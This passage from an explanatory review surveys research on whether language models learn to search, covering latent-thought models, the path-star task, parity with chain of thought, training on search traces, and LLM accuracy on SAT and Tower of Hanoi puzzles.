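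Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model that was trained on Coconut's schedule but received learned tokens in place of fed-back thoughts. The pattern reversed when they changed the schedule and kept the feedback. They also removed the thoughts from trained models and measured accuracy again. All the models in the table are versions of GPT-2 Small.

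| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

If Coconut scores the same on the graph task without its thoughts, its high score can't depend on a search in them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe traced the score to training. In their tests, Coconut scored 98% and a GPT-2 Small model trained to answer immediately scored 76%, but only Coconut had been trained on worked solutions. When they trained a single model on the same data to answer both with thoughts and immediately, the difference disappeared.

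Coconut's thoughts do have some effect on its answers in the graph task, however. Aswal and colleagues found a few directions in the thought vectors to which the output was especially sensitive. Strongly amplifying these directions changed the answer more often than amplifying random ones did. A model can have one way of computing an answer that uses its thoughts and another that bypasses them.

On arithmetic the thoughts clearly matter, and they look more like shortened written steps than a search. One problem is to find how long it takes to finish three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated Coconut's thoughts into their nearest tokens, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order. Across models, they could recover a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems each model got right.

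Longer chains are less reliable. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained small CODI models on a calculation with repeated steps. Each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With two or three steps, every intermediate result appeared in the model's vectors. With four or more, usually only the last one or two did.

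Using 50 as the modulus helps the model skip steps. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information from earlier steps no longer matters. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps all values distinct, so the model has to keep track of all the earlier steps. With a prime modulus, accuracy fell and the intermediate results mostly disappeared from the vectors.

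### A search circuit that does affect the answer

A model seems to learn a parallel search when it must rely on its thoughts to answer. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained a four-layer transformer that can read the graph while it produces six thoughts but has to answer from those thoughts alone. They trained it without worked solutions on paths of three to six links and tested it on paths of seven to twelve.

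On the longer paths, this model did best, slightly ahead of one that could look back at the question. A model that wrote out its steps did worst, although it had learned from correct proofs. Another model answered immediately, and a fourth received identical pause tokens in place of thoughts. These last two relied partly on a shortcut: in the training data, the right answer tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this difference without changing the path, both models' accuracy dropped sharply. The model that wrote out its steps hardly used this shortcut, but it chose its first step partly by the number of links into and out of the nodes next to the start.

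To test for search, the researchers made a second version of each problem by swapping the ends of two links, so that the other answer became correct. They then copied one thought from a run on the second version into a run on the first. If a search spreads outward from the start, a swap near the start should affect early thoughts, and a deeper swap should affect only later ones. The results followed this pattern. With a swap at depth four on paths of eight links, copying a thought increased the share of switched answers by as much as 70 percentage points.

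Eight of the network's 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks reproduced most of its behaviour. With the rest replaced by their average outputs, the network made the same choice as the full one on 91% of new problems, compared with 56% for random sets of eight. One head looks up the links that leave the nodes reached so far, and a feed-forward block helps add the results to the next thought. This process resembles the construction of Zhu and colleagues, except that one thought can cover more than one link.

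These results are compatible with those of Aswal and colleagues, whose models could answer directly from the question and usually did. Even in Cheng and Zhang's experiment, the model that could look back at the question showed a less clear progression from early to late thoughts. Their test graphs have 28 nodes and 38 links, so a frontier fits easily into the network's 256-entry vectors. The experiment is good evidence for parallel search through nodes, but it doesn't test a problem with exponentially many candidates that can't merge.

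### Changes of mind between loops

Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, and its last layers can turn the state after any loop into an answer, so researchers can track how an answer develops. Cui and Ye gave it 260 questions with four options each and recorded the probability of every option after each of 30 loops. The probabilities were roughly equal at first, and then one option became more likely than the others. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one option for at least three loops and later switched to another.

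In 72% of switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, on a question about classifying starfish, it first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". The new choice was correct in 52% of switches, and accuracy was 34% higher when the model switched than when it didn't. The probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd.

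Cui and Ye call this search and backtracking. Their measurements also fit a simpler account, in which early loops respond to similar words and later loops retrieve the relevant fact. Cui and Ye changed the answer options but not the vectors inside the network, so their results can't distinguish the two accounts. The question supplies all four candidate answers. A SAT solver that backtracks has to generate its candidates and keep track of which ones a contradiction has ruled out, but the model could produce these results without doing either.

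### Stuck near a wrong answer

Looped models often take longer on hard puzzles, and Lai and colleagues studied how that time is spent. They ran four kinds of latent reasoning model on Sudoku, mazes, number puzzles and ARC-AGI. These models start from an arbitrary internal vector and loop until the vector stops changing. The researchers varied the starting vector slightly and counted the loops each run needed.

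On easy puzzles, similar starting vectors led to similar numbers of loops, but on hard ones, a tiny change in the starting vector could make a run many times longer. A map of the loop counts had a fractal pattern, with new detail at every level of zoom.

The slow runs spent much of their time near saddle points. A saddle point is a state that draws the vector in from most directions and lets it escape in only a few, so the vector can linger there, like a ball at the top of a mountain pass. When Lai and colleagues decoded the vectors there, they found almost-correct solutions, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit and routes that ended in a dead end. A conventional solver can lose time similarly when it fills in many cells before an early mistake causes a contradiction.

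They also followed a small looped transformer as it learned to solve systems of equations modulo 3 with eight unknowns, which have 3^8 = 6,561 candidate solutions. Early in training, many runs settled permanently on wrong solutions. After about 150,000 training steps, those solutions became unstable and accuracy rose abruptly. Runs still slowed near the wrong solutions but then moved on. The sensitivity to small changes came only from unknowns that take several steps of elimination to find.

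Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably cause such slowdowns. However, Gaussian elimination solves the equations in their example in polynomial time. A model that lingers near wrong solutions may be using a slow method on an easy problem, so the lingering doesn't prove that the problem requires a long search.

Running a recursive model for more steps often lets it solve problems it would otherwise fail. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), a recursive model solved 59.2% of its puzzles within its usual 16 steps. When it continued for up to 512 steps, with no further training, it solved 87.5%. Of the 408 puzzles still unsolved at step 16, it later solved 283, half of them by step 62. The puzzles it never solved weren't rated as more difficult than the rest, and the model's internal vectors were still changing strongly at step 512.

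## Whether training finds a search procedure

Pan and colleagues built their SAT-solving transformer by choosing its weights directly. A language model instead gets its weights from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on the training text. This process can fail to find a search procedure that the network could easily carry out. Whether it finds one depends heavily on the training examples, especially on whether they include intermediate steps.

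### One hard step and a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced a small test of this called the path-star task. Suppose three arms lead away from a node S:

- S to K to B to T
- S to D to M to F
- S to R to C to H

The model reads the nine links in random order, followed by the start S and the goal F. It must then write S, D, M, F. Only D is hard to predict, because three links leave S but only one leaves D and one leaves M. A solver that starts at the goal can find D easily, because only M links to F and only D links to M.

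In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts M, it already has D in its input and only needs to find the link that starts with D. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to trace a whole arm only from predicting D.

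That single token gives the network very little guidance, because predicting it requires a chain of several lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the result no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a chain of l operations from such a token takes time proportional to at least |C|^l, where |C| is the number of candidates for each operation. With ten candidates and five operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations works.

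The researchers trained a small transformer and a recurrent network called Mamba from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it didn't lead to the goal.

This problem differs from the familiar complaint that small errors add up, because here the model never learns the first step. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time will make at least one mistake in 87% of 200-token answers, but software that checks the text and backtracks could repair many of those answers.

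Two changes helped. Even small models trained from scratch solved the task when they had to write the path backwards. Replacing the correct tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens, so that the model had to work out every node from the graph alone, worked only on some of the easier graphs. In one successful run, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards.

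### Why small changes make the task learnable

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) proved that a transformer can represent a solution and confirmed that training doesn't find it. Training a model to predict only the first node of the arm leaves no room for the shortcut, but this also failed in all 11 runs at each size, because the first node alone is too little to learn from. The shortcut therefore can't be the whole explanation.

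In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several ways to make the task learnable with teacher forcing. One is to let the goal be any node on the arm. When the goal is D or M, the model gets a one-step or two-step version of the problem, which teaches it part of the longer one. Varying the length of the arms also works, as does hiding some of the correct tokens so that the model has to follow two or more links at once. Another way is to train the model on branching trees and test it on path-star graphs. This may be why Brinkmann and colleagues' network, which was trained on trees, learned the backward method without special help.

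Frydenlund had models list the first node of every arm together with the arm's last node. The models identified both sets of nodes but usually couldn't match each first node to its last node, and only 4 of 80 runs went on to solve the task. Matching them doesn't require choosing between arms, so the hard part seems to be following an arm through a shuffled list rather than planning.

Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds a training target for the order of later tokens, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts future subgoals into the training text. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) compares ordinary models with ones that don't write from left to right. Frydenlund argues that path-star is a poor test of new designs because minor changes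 to the data make it learnable.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a "textbook adversarial example" and blames the next-token objective. But training can succeed with the same objective and slightly different data, so the task is weak evidence that next-token prediction can't teach planning in general. Frydenlund's methods don't settle the matter either, because all of them worked less well with longer arms or more arms, and the experiments stopped at five arms and 15 nodes per arm.

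### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) used more varied graphs. Their models received a start, a goal and a list of one-way links that formed no cycles, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps a solver must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

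Random graphs were poor training data because most need a lookahead of only one or two, and longer lookaheads become exponentially rarer. The researchers therefore also generated "balanced" graphs, in which every lookahead was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The model trained on random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five, while the one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

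To find out how the successful models worked, the researchers traced the effects of changing individual attention weights and inputs. The vector for each node holds a set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, the model expands each node's set by adding the set of a node already in it. Training had therefore found a version of the doubling method that theorists had constructed by hand.

However, the learned version often merged smaller sets than it could have, since the training problems didn't require the maximum reach. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

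With eight layers and a fixed number of examples, the share of runs that learned the training data shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. Bigger networks didn't fix this. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, they reached a mediocre solution sooner, but a network's size showed no relation to how long it took to find the good one.

Writing out steps helped only partly. When the model had to continue the record of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up, three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but the model still struggled more as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn the task but more total computation. These networks were tiny compared with most language models, and Kim, He and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

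Training examples can also be too hard. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes in a graph are connected if no two connected nodes are more than 3^L links apart, which is 27 links for three layers. Graphs within this limit push training towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each node has. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

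### What partial results buy

Parity gives the clearest comparison between learning from answers and learning from steps. In the earlier hidden-parity problem, the solver had all its observations of the switches and the lamp at once and could combine them by elimination. In training, the network processes each observation separately and has to encode the hidden subset in its weights.

Gradient descent works best when a nearly right answer scores better than a wrong one, which isn't the case in parity. If 32 switches matter and a model uses 31 of them, its prediction matches the lamp for exactly half of all settings, the same as if it used a random subset. With 64 switches, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 subsets of 32. The gradient hardly depends on which subset is correct, so a tiny error in the gradient can hide all the information about which one it is.

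Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a limit on training for d switches, when the number that matter grows in proportion to d. They code the lamp as +1 or −1, so a model that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. If the size of the model's gradients grows at most polynomially with d, no training method that uses polynomially many gradients is guaranteed to do noticeably better. In the proof, each gradient may contain an exponentially small error, chosen to do the most harm. This version assumes exponentially many examples, and the result is weaker with polynomially many.

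The theorem covers only methods that learn from gradients averaged over all the examples. Kim and Suzuki point out that elimination is still fast because it can combine individual observations. Earlier work proved that some neural networks can learn parity in polynomial time when each update uses a small sample of the data. Learning parity from answers alone is therefore hard for a broad class of training methods, but not for all of them.

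The result changes completely if each example includes partial results. For eight hidden switches, these could be the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, and finally of all eight. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can then learn any hidden subset in a single update. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The number of hidden switches is a power of two.
- There are somewhat more than d^2 examples.
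- During training, the model receives the correct earlier results when it predicts the next one.
- The feed-forward layer is fixed in advance and turns the average of two values into their parity.

The model then only has to learn which two values to combine at each step. Sixty-four switches form 2,016 pairs. The right pair always predicts the first partial result, while any other pair predicts it half the time, so the gradient clearly points toward the right one.

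In experiments with 64 switches, 32 of them hidden, a model trained only on answers learned nothing. A model trained with correct partial results in its input solved the problem. A third model was scored on its partial results but not given the correct ones. It improved at the early steps but never got the final answer right, because its errors accumulated. It succeeded when the researchers added a check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

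Whoever writes the partial results must already know the hidden subset. The theorem therefore explains how a model can learn a procedure that someone else found, but not how it can find one itself. The distinction matters less when no subset is hidden and the model must compute the parity of all the bits. For that task, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with written steps than without them.

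Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for tracking rearrangements, which fixed-depth transformers probably can't do in one pass. Gradient descent on worked examples teaches a one-layer transformer to do this by writing the state after each move. For general rearrangements, the trained model can handle lists of moves only a constant factor longer than those it learned from. But by solving lists twice as long, training on its own solutions, and repeating, it can learn to handle still longer lists without further worked examples.

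### Limits on learning from sequences

Some rules are hard to learn even with a lot of information about every token. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) studies a learner that sees valid strings and, at every position, a list of all the symbols that could come next. These lists can make learning much easier. For example, if a rule fixes the values of certain bits, a learner can work out the whole rule from one labelled string, because the list at each fixed bit contains only one symbol.

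However, an extra bit can make nearly all of these labels useless. Suppose f is a hidden yes-or-no rule for strings of N bits. A longer string, made by adding one bit to the end, is valid if f accepts the first N bits or the last bit is 1. Until the last position, both symbols are allowed, since the string can still end in 1. At the last position, 1 is always allowed, and 0 is allowed only if f accepts the first N bits. Each string therefore provides one useful label, f's answer, which is what an ordinary learner would receive.

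Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had already proved that learning some rules from such answers is as hard as breaking the RSA cryptosystem or factoring certain large numbers. A finite-state machine can apply some of these rules in one pass, using a number of states that grows polynomially with N. Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction extends this result to next-symbol labels and applies to any efficient learner, including a neural network. (They had argued in a 2023 workshop paper that such learning was feasible, but have since retracted the claim.) A transformer that writes its steps could easily apply such a rule if someone gave it the right weights, but learning the rule from examples is hard.

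A different limit applies when no setting of the weights matches the training text exactly, as with lists of products and their factors. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the model that next-token training finds with the best one the network could represent. It measures error with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities of whole texts. If some setting of the weights is exactly right, the error needn't grow with the length of the text. Otherwise, for texts of H tokens, the trained model's error can be about H times that of the best model.

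Changing the loss function doesn't remove the factor of H if the new loss is still a sum over individual tokens. A method that compares whole texts can avoid the factor, but it is too slow to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, even for a simple class of models. These are worst-case results, so they don't predict how a particular language model will do on a particular puzzle.

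### Learning from mistakes

Most written solutions leave out failed attempts. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from training examples that include them. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 45 from 3, 4, 6 and 9 with 9 − 4 = 5, then 6 + 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45. A clean solution contains only these three steps, while a search trace also includes the combinations that failed and each return to an earlier position.

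The researchers trained two models with 250 million parameters each on the same 500,000 problems. One learned from the best solutions, and the other from traces produced by 12 simple search programs. Only 57% of the traces reached the target, so the model trained on them saw far fewer correct answers. It still solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the model trained on the best solutions. The model trained on traces averaged about two arithmetic errors per trace.

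A model that writes only the solution can't recover from a wrong first step, so it has to choose that step correctly before writing anything, as in path-star. A search trace lets it try a step and drop it. However, Countdown with four numbers is a small search problem, with 24 ways to choose and combine the first pair, then 12, then 4, for a total of 1,152 sequences. The difficulty for a language model is the amount of text, since a trace for five numbers can take 60,000 tokens.

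Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in "Beyond A*", using mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Their traces came from A-star, a search algorithm that always continues from the position with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Each trace lists every position A-star adds to its search and every position it finishes with, followed by the shortest plan.

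Models trained on traces found the best plan more often than models trained only on plans, even when the trace models were smaller and had a tenth as many examples. In more than 90% of the test mazes, the trace models reproduced traces thousands of tokens long without a wrong token. This is strong evidence against the idea that errors must accumulate in long outputs. With enough data, though, models trained only on plans caught up with the weakest trace model. Performance also fell as the mazes grew.

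Kim, He and colleagues also trained models on search records, and their results are less of a contradiction than they may seem. They too found that models could learn the steps of a search at every size they tested. All three studies support the view that search records make search easier to learn, but none shows a model learning a procedure that works at every size.

### Rewards for correct answers

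A model that copies search programs will also copy their inefficiencies. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own outputs score, can improve on those programs. For puzzles with checkable answers, a program can assign the scores, so nobody has to write out the right search.

Gandhi and colleagues tried two versions. In STaR, the model writes many attempts, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those and repeats the process. APA rewards correct and short traces, and uses another network to estimate how promising an unfinished trace is. The improved models solved 36% of the problems that the original search programs had failed on, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve. Those programs explored only part of the search space, so an exhaustive search could have solved these problems too.

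Lehnert and colleagues had their model write several traces for each training puzzle. They replaced the original trace in the training data whenever a new one was shorter and still ended in the best plan. After retraining, the model solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A-star program it had learned from.

Both methods need some initial successes. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 attempts will all fail, leaving nothing to reward. In both studies, the model had first learned to search from traces. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) uses known solutions to make successes more common. When a search fails, the method inserts the next correct step at a suitable point in the trace and lets the model continue from there. The model then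 trains on the repaired search, which resembles its own writing more than a clean solution would.

### When traces hurt

Traces can also make a model worse. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof or disproof written for the proof checker Lean. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether a statement was true. Some models learned to write the proof first, including its dead ends, and others learned to answer immediately. The researchers trained them on the shorter half of the proofs and tested them on statements that needed longer ones.

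In the title, a "boule" (a round loaf) is a task with many different problems that each take fairly few steps, and a "baguette" (a long, thin loaf) is a task with less variety but more steps per problem.

| Statements | Variety | Proof steps | Usually more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any logical connectives | Highest | Fewer | Writing the proof |
| Only "if … then" | High | Fewer | Writing the proof |
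| Whether a statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Lowest | More | Answering immediately |
| Pigeonhole problems | Low | Most | Answering immediately |

In a pigeonhole problem, each pigeon can use only certain holes, and the task is to decide whether some hole must hold two pigeons. A model with 7 billion parameters scored up to 50 percentage points higher on these problems when it answered immediately than when it wrote out a proof first. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long, but the answer depends only on whether every pigeon can have its own hole, which a standard matching algorithm decides in polynomial time. The proof was therefore unnecessary for finding the answer. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that answers directly may also have found useful patterns in the statements.

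On the deep problems, the models that wrote proofs often never finished writing. Most of their failures weren't wrong verdicts, and they made fewer of those errors overall. Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives another explanation, that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer. That explanation comes from a much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer decides whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. The longest chain a network could learn grew in proportion to its width when it answered immediately, but only with the square root of its width when it wrote out the chain. Tong and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains the large models' failures.

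Tong and colleagues also trained every model on the same fixed set of proofs, written by a program that always tried the alternatives in the same order, and no model was rewarded for finding a shorter route. Lehnert and colleagues' puzzle solver did shorten its searches when training favoured shorter ones. Reinforcement learning might therefore remove some of the disadvantage on deep problems, but Tong and colleagues didn't test this.

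## How large models perform on search problems

Large language models can solve small search problems by writing out their reasoning. On SAT, tested models became unreliable at a few dozen variables, a size that an ordinary solver handles in a fraction of a second. A model that can run code can leave the search to such a solver, so a correct answer obtained that way doesn't show that the network did the search.

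Most of the detailed SAT scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra have followed, so these scores don't show how well the newest models perform.

### SAT formulas in pairs

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra and colleagues (2025) varied the number of clauses per variable in random 3-SAT formulas. The models' accuracy dropped on the harder formulas near the phase transition. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, showed more signs of having learned to search than the other models.

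Accuracy on random formulas can mislead, however. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is nearly always right well below the transition, where nearly every formula has a solution, and nearly always wrong well above it. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that most of the 12 models they tested behaved much like this. On 1,600 formulas with 75 variables, these models were nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and nearly always wrong at 5 or more. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as clauses were added, and even its answers changed later and more gradually than they should have.

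The researchers also asked each model how many guesses and reversals it had made. A conventional solver's count peaks near the transition, but the models' reported counts didn't. This is weak evidence about how the models worked, because a model could search and still miscount.

To remove the advantage of a fixed answer, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas. These four clauses have no solution:

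(A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A or B) and (not A or not B)

Changing "not A" to "A" in the last clause makes the formula true when A and B are both true. The researchers made 70 such pairs at each size by changing one literal or deleting one clause, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both formulas right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

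With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right, while models not trained for reasoning typically got less than 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5's score was 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before timing out. At most about a fifth of all pairs can therefore have two answers, so the 35% must leave out the timeouts. Counting timeouts as failures would lower the score to about 7% or less.

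GPT-5 can't have written out every assignment even at the smaller size, because 25 variables have 34 million assignments. It must have ruled out many at once or used some other clue to the answer. The failures at 50 variables don't show that written search is impossible at that size, either. The hand-built transformer of Pan and colleagues never exceeded a token bound that, if it holds for larger formulas, comes to about 6,400 tokens for 50 variables. A model that used 20 tokens of ordinary prose for each of those would need 128,000, which is long but feasible. (The paired formulas might need longer searches, since they are unsatisfiable despite having relatively few clauses.)

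GPT-5 did well on 2-SAT pairs with up to 50 variables. Since 2-SAT has a fast algorithm, this suggests that the difficulty of the search is what causes trouble. But 2-SAT formulas are also shorter, which leaves fewer chances to misread them. A 3-SAT formula of the tested kind with 50 variables has about 190 clauses and 560 literals, while a 2-SAT formula near its own phase transition has about 50 clauses and 100 literals.

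Zhang and colleagues then translated the formulas into graph and packing problems with the same answers. Most models gave the same answer to both versions more than 80% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of stable decision rules. Such rules needn't involve any search, since a model that called everything satisfiable would also give matching answers every time.

### Formulas that are hard for a solver

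If a model searches roughly as a SAT solver does, formulas that require more work from the solver should also be harder for the model. Verma tested this in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) with Tseitin formulas, which encode a contradiction about odd and even numbers.

Suppose three towns form a triangle, with a road between each pair, and exactly one of the two roads at each town must be open. Adding up the open roads at every town counts each open road twice, so the total must be even. But one open road per town gives a total of three, so no choice of open roads works. The same argument applies to larger maps whenever the numbers of open roads required at each town add up to an odd number.

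Conventional solvers combine clauses instead of using this counting argument, and how long that takes depends on the map. On a ladder-shaped map, they can work from one end to the other. On an expander, a map so interconnected that it has no narrow place to cut, the proof they need grows exponentially. Verma closely matched the two kinds of formula in size, clauses per variable and maximum clause length.

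For formulas with about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into 51 times as many contradictions on expanders as on ladders, averaged over ten of each kind. Three language models, taken together, were only 1.7 percentage points more accurate on ladders, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the two figures come from formulas of different sizes. Verma tested the models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and Glucose's average gap was only about 3.5-fold for the sizes up to 24. At larger sizes the models' accuracy was too low for a useful comparison. The stronger evidence is that the harder kind varied from model to model. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 60 formulas of each kind, with Glucose's median number of contradictions at about 24 variables for comparison.

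| Formulas | Solution exists | Contradictions in Glucose | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tseitin, expander | No | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Tseitin, ladder | No | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, 6 clauses per variable | No | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, 3 clauses per variable | Yes | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Llama 4 got every dense random formula wrong, although these are the easiest of the three unsatisfiable kinds for Glucose. It did much better on the expanders, which are harder for Glucose. Mistral's low score on satisfiable formulas is mostly due to missing verdicts, which Verma counted as wrong.

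The models' verdicts probably depended on something other than a completed search or proof. Equal accuracy on ladders and expanders wouldn't be enough to prove that they weren't reasoning, because a model that used the counting argument would also do equally well on both. But such a model would get nearly all of them right, and these models got about a third.

The length of the models' responses supports this. Llama 3.3's median response was 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders. That is about five tokens for each contradiction Glucose needed on a 24-variable expander, too few to write out the same kind of search.

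Verma's main results provide little evidence about newer reasoning models. The three models in the table were released between December 2024 and December 2025, and none is a dedicated reasoning model. They also had to give only a verdict, not an assignment or a proof, so a correct answer could be a guess. Verma did test one reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a budget of 16,384 tokens. It used a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, although solver effort would predict more on expanders. With twice the budget and larger formulas, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

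### Zebra puzzles and lists of moves

Puzzle scores from early 2025 similarly decline as the puzzles get larger. OpenAI's o1 solved 81% of the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogic, but its score fell from 97% on the smallest puzzles to about 43% on the largest. It reasoned in writing, without using code.

The best-known dispute about such results began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, and asked for every move. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

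*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with Claude Opus listed as co-author, made three objections. First, the full list of moves can exceed the model's output limit. Second, some versions of the river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so no model could have passed. Third, the models could write a program that prints the moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi when Lawsen asked for one. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke, but the objections are still worth answering.

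The output limit explains the models' failures only in the largest cases. They had already failed at ten discs, where the 1,023 moves take about 10,000 tokens, at about ten tokens per move, and the limit is 64,000. Twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens, which don't fit if the model drafts the whole list in its reasoning and then repeats it. The solution for 13 discs exceeds the limit even without a draft.

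The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is correct, but it too affects only large cases. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings, although it could nearly always write the 31 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with five discs.

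The Tower of Hanoi has a fixed rule for every move, while the river crossing requires the solver to choose between moves. The search is still tiny, because six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can form only 128 positions. An exponentially large search space therefore can't explain the model's failure on the river crossing. The model may have seen fewer worked solutions of this puzzle in training, or lost track of who was on which bank.

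Asking a model for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi tests whether it knows the method. The standard program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so writing it doesn't show that the model can carry out a thousand steps or find an unfamiliar solution.

### How small errors add up

A small, constant error rate can produce a sudden collapse in accuracy. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 1 − e, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes n moves with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls to one half at about 0.69/e moves. Each added disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles n, so accuracy that declines gradually as the number of moves grows appears to drop suddenly when researchers plot it against the number of discs.

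| Discs | Moves | 1% errors per move | 0.1% errors | 0.01% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% | 66% |

Long reasoning can succeed despite this formula if something catches the errors, although critics of next-token prediction sometimes use the formula to argue that it must fail. A model can check its work, and software can run each step several times and take the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of seven answers is wrong about once in three million steps. At that rate, the system would finish all 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs about 70% of the time.

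In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) did finish them. They gave the model the rule for choosing moves, asked for one move at a time, and settled each one by repeated votes. Voting wouldn't remove errors that a model makes every time, but these evidently weren't common enough to matter here.

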